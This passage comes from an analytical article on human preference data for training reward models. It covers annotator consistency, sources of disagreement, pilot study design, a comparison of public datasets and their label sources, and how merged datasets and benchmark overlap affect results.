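The two headline figures also look too high. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half of that, or 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly sampled five annotators per prompt. Compared with sampling from everyone, sampling only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and sampling only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. Adding the two counts gives 18.7%, so the published figure may combine two separate comparisons.

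Ghafouri and colleagues argue that simple inattention doesn't explain their results, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a team can't screen for it in advance. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering by their measure would produce a better reward model.

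They are still right that some people give very different scores to nearly identical items, and that you can't detect this from a dataset with one label per person per item. But the evidence doesn't yet support discarding half the annotators.

### When disagreement is information

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat disagreement between annotators as something to learn from. For *Diverging Preferences*, they obtained the individual answers behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Before any filtering, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference.

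The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, several of which could apply to one pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For instance, one person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got answers of 356 and 53 words. Vague prompts contributed to about a fifth of disagreements in each dataset. Factual mistakes and other errors in the responses contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

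Reward models trained in the usual way scored one response clearly higher than the other even when annotators were split. Including every annotator's answer in the training data did not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict a range of rewards for each response, which made them better at recognizing pairs that divided annotators.

However, they inferred the causes by reading the responses, not by asking annotators, and when three of them labelled the same pairs independently, their kappa was just under 0.6. If nobody judges a pair twice, we can't tell a person who always likes short answers from one who chose the short answer on a whim.

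PluriHarms, by Li and colleagues, also leaves unclear how much of the disagreement between annotators is stable. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. Models adapted to individual annotators also predicted ratings better, so the differences can't all be random. But annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits. Having annotators rate even 20 of the 150 prompts again would have helped to show how much of the remaining variation was stable.

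Repeated items help a team decide how to treat a split vote:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People repeat their answers and agree with each other | A shared standard, or a shared shortcut | Compare with expert labels |
| People repeat their answers but disagree with each other | Different tastes, or different readings of the question | Read their reasons and keep every answer |
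| People don't repeat their answers | Weak preferences, confusion or carelessness | Clarify the task, allow ties or drop the item |

### A pilot before the main contract

A pilot can cover all three patterns at modest cost. This one uses ten annotators, each of whom makes 150 judgements. In the first session they judge 90 pairs, including 20 that experts have already labelled. A few days later, they judge 60 of the other pairs again:

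| Part of the pilot | Judgements per person | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 70 | Agreement between annotators |
| Expert-labelled pairs | 20 | Whether annotators apply the intended standard |
| Exact repeats | 20 | Whether people give the same answer again |
| Repeats with the responses swapped | 20 | Whether position affects the choice |
| Repeats with the question reworded | 20 | Whether wording affects the choice |

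Expert-labelled pairs should include cases where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a short correct response beside a long false one. Experts should label the pairs independently, and the team should keep only those on which the experts agree. Annotators for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023) took a similar test, on 35 sample responses, at the end of their training. The pairs should cover only qualities that have a standard, because matters of taste have no expert answer.

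**Exact repeats.** Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For large projects, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items. Twenty repeats can expose someone who is answering at random, but they can't reliably rank competent annotators. Someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

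**Swapped order.** In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether annotators favoured the response they read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. Showing annotators the same pairs in both orders would show whether order affects their choices.

A reworded question must keep the original meaning. "Does this response assist the user effectively?" is a fair substitute for "Is this response helpful?" But changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion, so an annotator could reasonably answer differently.

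The exact repeats are the baseline for the other two. Suppose people choose the same response in 80% of exact repeats, 79% of reworded ones and 68% of swapped ones. The wording probably makes little difference, but position changes about one choice in eight beyond the usual inconsistency. In that case, the team should randomize the order of responses in the main project, and perhaps show close pairs in both orders.

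Annotators should write a sentence or two explaining each choice on the expert-labelled pairs and on any ordinary pair they find difficult. If two people consistently disagree and one writes about accuracy while the other writes about warmth, the criteria need revising. Written reasons can be rationalizations, so it's also worth talking to a few annotators about how they chose.

If the team changes the instructions after the pilot, it should test them with new annotators and new pairs, because the original annotators will remember the old instructions and pairs. It should also calculate kappa before removing any answers, and release the individual answers with the dataset so that others can check them.

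## Which public datasets avoid proxy labels

Most of the well-known datasets with human annotators avoid proxy labels, at least for the question the annotators answered. OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons, NVIDIA's HelpSteer series and PRM800K are the clearest cases, because their annotators had detailed written criteria. HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and Arena's votes also record direct judgements, but their annotators mostly applied their own criteria. SHP, UltraFeedback, Nectar and the large merged datasets rely wholly or mainly on proxies.

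Some releases from 2026 have direct labels. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people chose between two assistant replies and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left something out. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, at least three people chose between the reports in each pair. Other releases use proxies. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces CreativePreferences, a dataset of 2.8 million texts with labels from votes, prizes and editors' decisions. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) includes a set of value dilemmas with automatically generated labels.

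Three more datasets are mixtures. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, merged seven datasets into Skywork-Preference. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, added a label to a later version of Skywork-Preference to make INF-ORM-Preference. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, built UltraMix from five other datasets.

The table leaves out datasets meant only for testing. A dash means that readers will need to look up that detail on the data card. Licences can change, so they are worth checking on the card even where there is no dash.

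| Dataset | Who or what gave the label | Quality asked about | Label source | Instructions public? | Individual labels public? | Licence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summary comparisons (2020) | About 80 contractors | Overall quality, from six criteria | Stated criteria | Yes | Yes | – | Reddit posts only; favours length |
| WebGPT comparisons | Contractors | Relevance, coherence, support from sources | Stated criteria | Yes | – | – | The source itself may be wrong |
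| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5 screened annotators per pair | Helpfulness, then correctness and clarity | Stated criteria | Yes | The three kept | CC BY 4.0 | No unsafe, medical or legal prompts |
| MultiPref | Four people per pair; GPT-4 separately | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness, overall preference | Stated criteria; AI judge | – | Yes | – | People often disagree |
| PRM800K | Screened labelers | Correctness of each step | Stated criteria | Yes | Yes | – | Mathematics only |
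| BeaverTails | Trained annotators | Safety and helpfulness, separately | Stated criteria | Yes | – | Non-commercial | Noisy rankings |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Annotators who saw GPT-4's advice | The same, plus severity | Stated criteria mixed with AI judge | Yes | – | Non-commercial | Human and AI judgement inseparable |
| Research-report pairs (2026) | 16 annotators, at least three per pair | Which report is better | Stated criteria | Yes | – | – | Small pool; no ties |
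| *PrivacyAlign* | Annotators, six items each | Leaks, omissions, preference | Stated criteria | – | – | – | Can't test a person's consistency |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | More helpful and honest, or more harmful | Own criteria | Yes | Winner only | MIT | Little fact-checking |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Order of replies | Mostly own criteria | Yes | Combined ranking | Apache 2.0 | No accuracy label |
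| PRISM | 1,500 people with profiles | How good each reply is | Own criteria | None given | Yes | – | People rarely judged the same replies |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | Best of four replies | Own criteria | – | Yes | – | Liking a reply isn't sharing its values |
| CoVal | About 1,000 people | Order of four replies; which criteria matter | Own criteria | – | – | – | Core criteria follow the dominant view |
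| Arena votes | Site visitors | Which answer is better | Own criteria | None given | Yes | – | Favours style; punishes refusals |
| SHP | Reddit voters | None | Behaviour | None | Vote totals | – | Voters also reward jokes |
| Stack Exchange pairs | Site voters | None | Behaviour | None | Vote totals | – | Older answers collect more votes |
| CreativePreferences | Readers, voters, editors | None set by the researchers | Behaviour; a little AI judging | None | Mostly totals | – | Each community rewards different things |
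| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Four aspects | AI judge | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's terms may limit commercial use | Faulty overall scores in early versions |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | Order of seven responses | AI judge | – | Ranking | As UltraFeedback | One misplaced answer spoils six pairs |
| Value Conflict Dilemma | An automatic pipeline | Which value an option favours | AI-generated | – | – | – | Nobody chose between the options |
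| Skywork-Preference | Mostly a reward model | Varies by row | Several | By source | By source | Commercial use may be limited | "Human" rows include rule-made pairs |
| INF-ORM-Preference | As Skywork, plus GPT-4o | Varies; strength of preference | Several | Rules for strength only | By source | Commercial use may be limited | GPT-4o can't reject a winner |
| UltraMix | People, AI judges and others | Varies by row | Several | By source | By source | – | A reward model helped choose the rows |

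CreativePreferences is better documented than many human datasets, with an audit of how each label arose, but few of its labels are direct. Only about 16 million of its 317 million recorded acts are individual decisions, reviews or votes. The rest are vote and engagement totals.

*PrivacyAlign* handles AI help for annotators better than PKU-SafeRLHF did. Annotators see an AI comparison of the replies only after submitting their first labels, choice and explanation, so it can't influence those answers. The interface also warns them about apparent contradictions, such as preferring the only reply they marked as leaking. The warning catches mistakes, but it may also discourage annotators from choosing that reply when they think the leak is trivial and the other reply is useless.

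### One file can hold several label sources

Skywork-Preference shows why "human and AI labels" isn't a sufficient description. These are the 81,973 pairs in its first version:

| Part | Pairs | Share | Annotator listed | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, four sets | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM | A reward model's highest and lowest scores among five responses |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 | GPT-4's judgement, in pairs with deliberate errors |
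| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Human | The higher helpfulness rating |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | Human | A rule about refusals |

At most 9% of the file has a winner based on people's judgements of how good the responses were, and those people rated the responses rather than choosing between them. The "human" rows add up to 17%, but that total includes the WildGuardMix pairs, whose responses nobody compared. WildGuardMix labels whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses, and Liu and colleagues used those labels to make refusals win on harmful prompts and lose on benign ones. The rule is sensible for most prompts, but it doesn't distinguish a helpful refusal from a curt one.

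The reward model used for most of the file often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter model higher than those from 70-billion-parameter models. Liu and colleagues suspected a bias and subtracted up to 0.1 from some scores by hand before selecting pairs.

INF-ORM-Preference adds a GPT-4o label to each pair, rating the winner as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), with no option to say that the loser was better. Yang, Qu and Tan then changed the values to 1, 3 and 10, so a "much better" pair counts ten times as much in training as a "slightly better" one. A row can therefore have a winner from human ratings and a weight based on GPT-4o's label.

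Merging datasets can also bring in test questions. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, reports that the first version of Skywork's dataset overlapped with RewardBench, a benchmark Skywork's reward model had topped. The overlap came through a Magpie dataset, and version 0.2 removed rows that shared long word sequences with the benchmark.

These problems are common in training data generally. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular datasets back through their sources and found 430 datasets joined by 971 links. In 17 of the 83, more than 1% of rows were duplicates. The rate was highest in open-instruct-v1, at 46%, because its sources overlapped. Caco-1.3M had inherited 38% of a mathematics test without listing that test as a source. Most of these are instruction datasets, so the rates may differ for preference data.

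### How to trace a sample of rows

Suppose a team wants to audit 200 rows of a merged file.

1. Sample each named source separately, as well as the whole file. A random 200 rows from Skywork's first version would contain about 145 from Magpie, and 200 rows have a 13% chance of missing a source that makes up 1% of a file.
2. Match the prompt and both responses against the original datasets. The prompt alone isn't enough, because UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Nectar took prompts from several shared collections, including HH-RLHF.
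3. Check that the winner is the same as in the original. If it isn't, find out who or what changed it.
4. Find out how the original dataset chose its winners. If it was itself a mixture, keep going.
5. For each row, write down the source and version, who or what picked the winner, any label added later, and the licence.

A HelpSteer2 row in INF-ORM-Preference might read "HelpSteer2; winner from human helpfulness ratings; strength from GPT-4o; CC BY 4.0 at source." Any row the team can't trace should count as proxy-labeled until someone finds its origin.

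Li and colleagues automated much of this work with language models that read papers, data cards and code repositories. Their system is meant to separate real sources from datasets that a paper merely mentions, and it discards any supposed source newer than the dataset built from it. People review the uncertain links. The system traces whole datasets, so someone still has to check individual rows.

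### What remains undocumented

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. HelpSteer3 gets fairly close, since NVIDIA published the comparisons and guidelines, but the guidelines don't cover how Scale AI or Translated trained their annotators. Part of the problem is that, according to Lambert, default contract terms often forbid customers from releasing the data they buy. He adds that the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown.

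Some teams publish a reward model but keep its data private. Skywork's second version used 40 million pairs, and Zhilin Wang suspected that some overlapped with test data. He removed an irrelevant formatting instruction from 154 test questions, along with the matching text in the answers. The model trained on the most data lost 13.6 points of accuracy, while four related models lost about 5. This is decent evidence that the model overfit to the test's format, but outsiders can't establish the cause without the data. Wang is also the first author of HelpSteer3, a competing dataset.

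Academic papers often leave out basic details too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. The finding is narrow, because a paper can define "helpful" carefully without saying what a value is.

Their figures on how many papers reported the number of annotators are less reliable. They report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number, but some of the 94 used AI raters or other people's data and had no annotators to count. They also report that 77% of the papers with human raters didn't give a number. If the 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The researchers who coded the papers barely agreed on this item beyond chance (kappa 0.06). Reporting does seem poor, but I wouldn't quote either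 figure as a precise rate.

### Size, noise and information content

More preference labels improve reward models less than one might expect. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained small and medium-sized reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF. Doubling the training set helped most with PKU-SafeRLHF, raising accuracy on that dataset by 2.4% to 4.7%. On RewardBench, extra data often made no difference or lowered scores. PKU-SafeRLHF was the best of the four for safety at every size, and 10,000 of its examples gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

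When Shen and colleagues also flipped 30% of the labels at random, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The models can still rank a pair correctly because the majority preference survives the flips. If 90% of people prefer response A, A still wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. But the gap in reward that best fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 0.7, and Shen and colleagues did see predictions move closer to 50%.

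The test covers only random errors, though, not shared habits such as picking copied sentences.

To study information content, Shen and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs whose responses differed more in meaning, as measured by a language model. The more varied pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Pairs of similar responses can also be very informative, such as two Everest answers that differ only in the temperature.

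Wang and colleagues tested larger reward models, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. JudgeBench, like RM-Bench, tests whether they can pick the better response:

| Training data | Pairs in dataset | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
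| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | About 80,000 | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | About 80,000 | 73.6 | 64.9 |

The two mixtures are the largest datasets here and did worst. NVIDIA both ran the test and made the winning datasets, so an outside replication would be useful. INF-ORM beat Skywork with essentially the same pairs, which suggests that GPT-4o's strength labels helped.

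A good reward-model score doesn't guarantee a good assistant, however. On Arena Hard, a test with 500 difficult user prompts, the assistant trained against the multilingual reward model scored 69.8, and the one trained against the English reward model scored 87.0. A third assistant scored 80.7, although it was trained against an older reward model that scored only 70.7 on RM-Bench. Each assistant trained on different prompts, which probably explains part of the gap.

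Direct labels don't always lead to higher benchmark scores. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on each of five datasets. The original, human-labelled HelpSteer raised average scores by less than half a point, while TuluDPO, a general-purpose mixture, raised them by three to four points. But HelpSteer was small, about a third of its prompts were mediocre or worse, and most of the tests measured knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether HelpSteer's labels reflect what people want.

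UltraMix did better than TuluDPO on key benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs, so careful selection can improve results. In four of the five source datasets, a reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat the remaining labels as suspect. Some are surely wrong, but InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so disagreement between the reward model and the labels on about a quarter of pairs isn't surprising.

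### Choosing data for a summarizer

OpenAI's 2020 comparisons are the natural starting point for a council that wants to summarize residents' letters. OpenAI reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the comparisons outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model that had only supervised training.

Letters differ from Reddit posts, though, and a current model makes different mistakes from one built in 2020. Lambert says preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. So the council could train a first reward model on the old comparisons, then pay for a few thousand new comparisons of its own model's summaries of real letters. Labelers should read the summaries before the letter, as OpenAI's did. The trial questions should include letters that open with background and end with a request, to catch blind copying.

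This is practical if each summary takes only a few minutes to check. But for research reports, the 2026 guidelines suggest 10 to 15 minutes per pair, so three judgements on each of the 5,651 pairs would take about 3,500 hours.

### Choosing data for a general assistant

HelpSteer3's English parts are the best first choice for a company building an English-language assistant, because the labels are direct, the criteria are public and the licence allows commercial use. The company should probably leave out the multilingual part at first, since adding it lowered both scores in NVIDIA's test.

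It would still need to fill three gaps:

- **Safety.** HelpSteer3 excludes unsafe prompts, and BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are for non-commercial use. HH-RLHF's harmlessness data is available, but it encourages evasive refusals, so a small new set of comparisons on when and how to refuse would be better.
- **Correct code.** HelpSteer3's annotators also judged comments and coding style. A reward model trained only on the code part scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code questions, below the 68.5% of one trained only on science and mathematics. Programs that run the code would be a useful proxy here.
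- **Length.** The English reward model picked the right concise answer 84.6% of the time when the wrong one was also concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was longer. The company should test for this before training against it.

The responses also come from models that were popular in August 2024, so the company will want some fresh comparisons from its own model.

### Choosing data for disagreement over values

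A system that has to represent conflicting views needs several people's answers to the same question. That makes Community Alignment the best fit if the users live in one of its five countries. PRISM is better for exploring a wider range of countries.

The developers should train the model to predict how opinion divides, rather than a single winner. But Community Alignment's shared sets can have as few as ten judges, too few to settle any one question. If six of ten choose a reply, the true share in the population could plausibly be from about 30% to 83%, even with a random sample. Patterns across hundreds of sets are more reliable.

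They would also need to ask people about the values themselves, as CoVal and Re3Culture do in different ways. The Value Conflict Dilemma set labels each option with the value it favours, and people confirmed about 98% of these labels in a check of 200 scenarios. The labels can help a model recognize which value an option favours, but they don't show how many people would choose that option.
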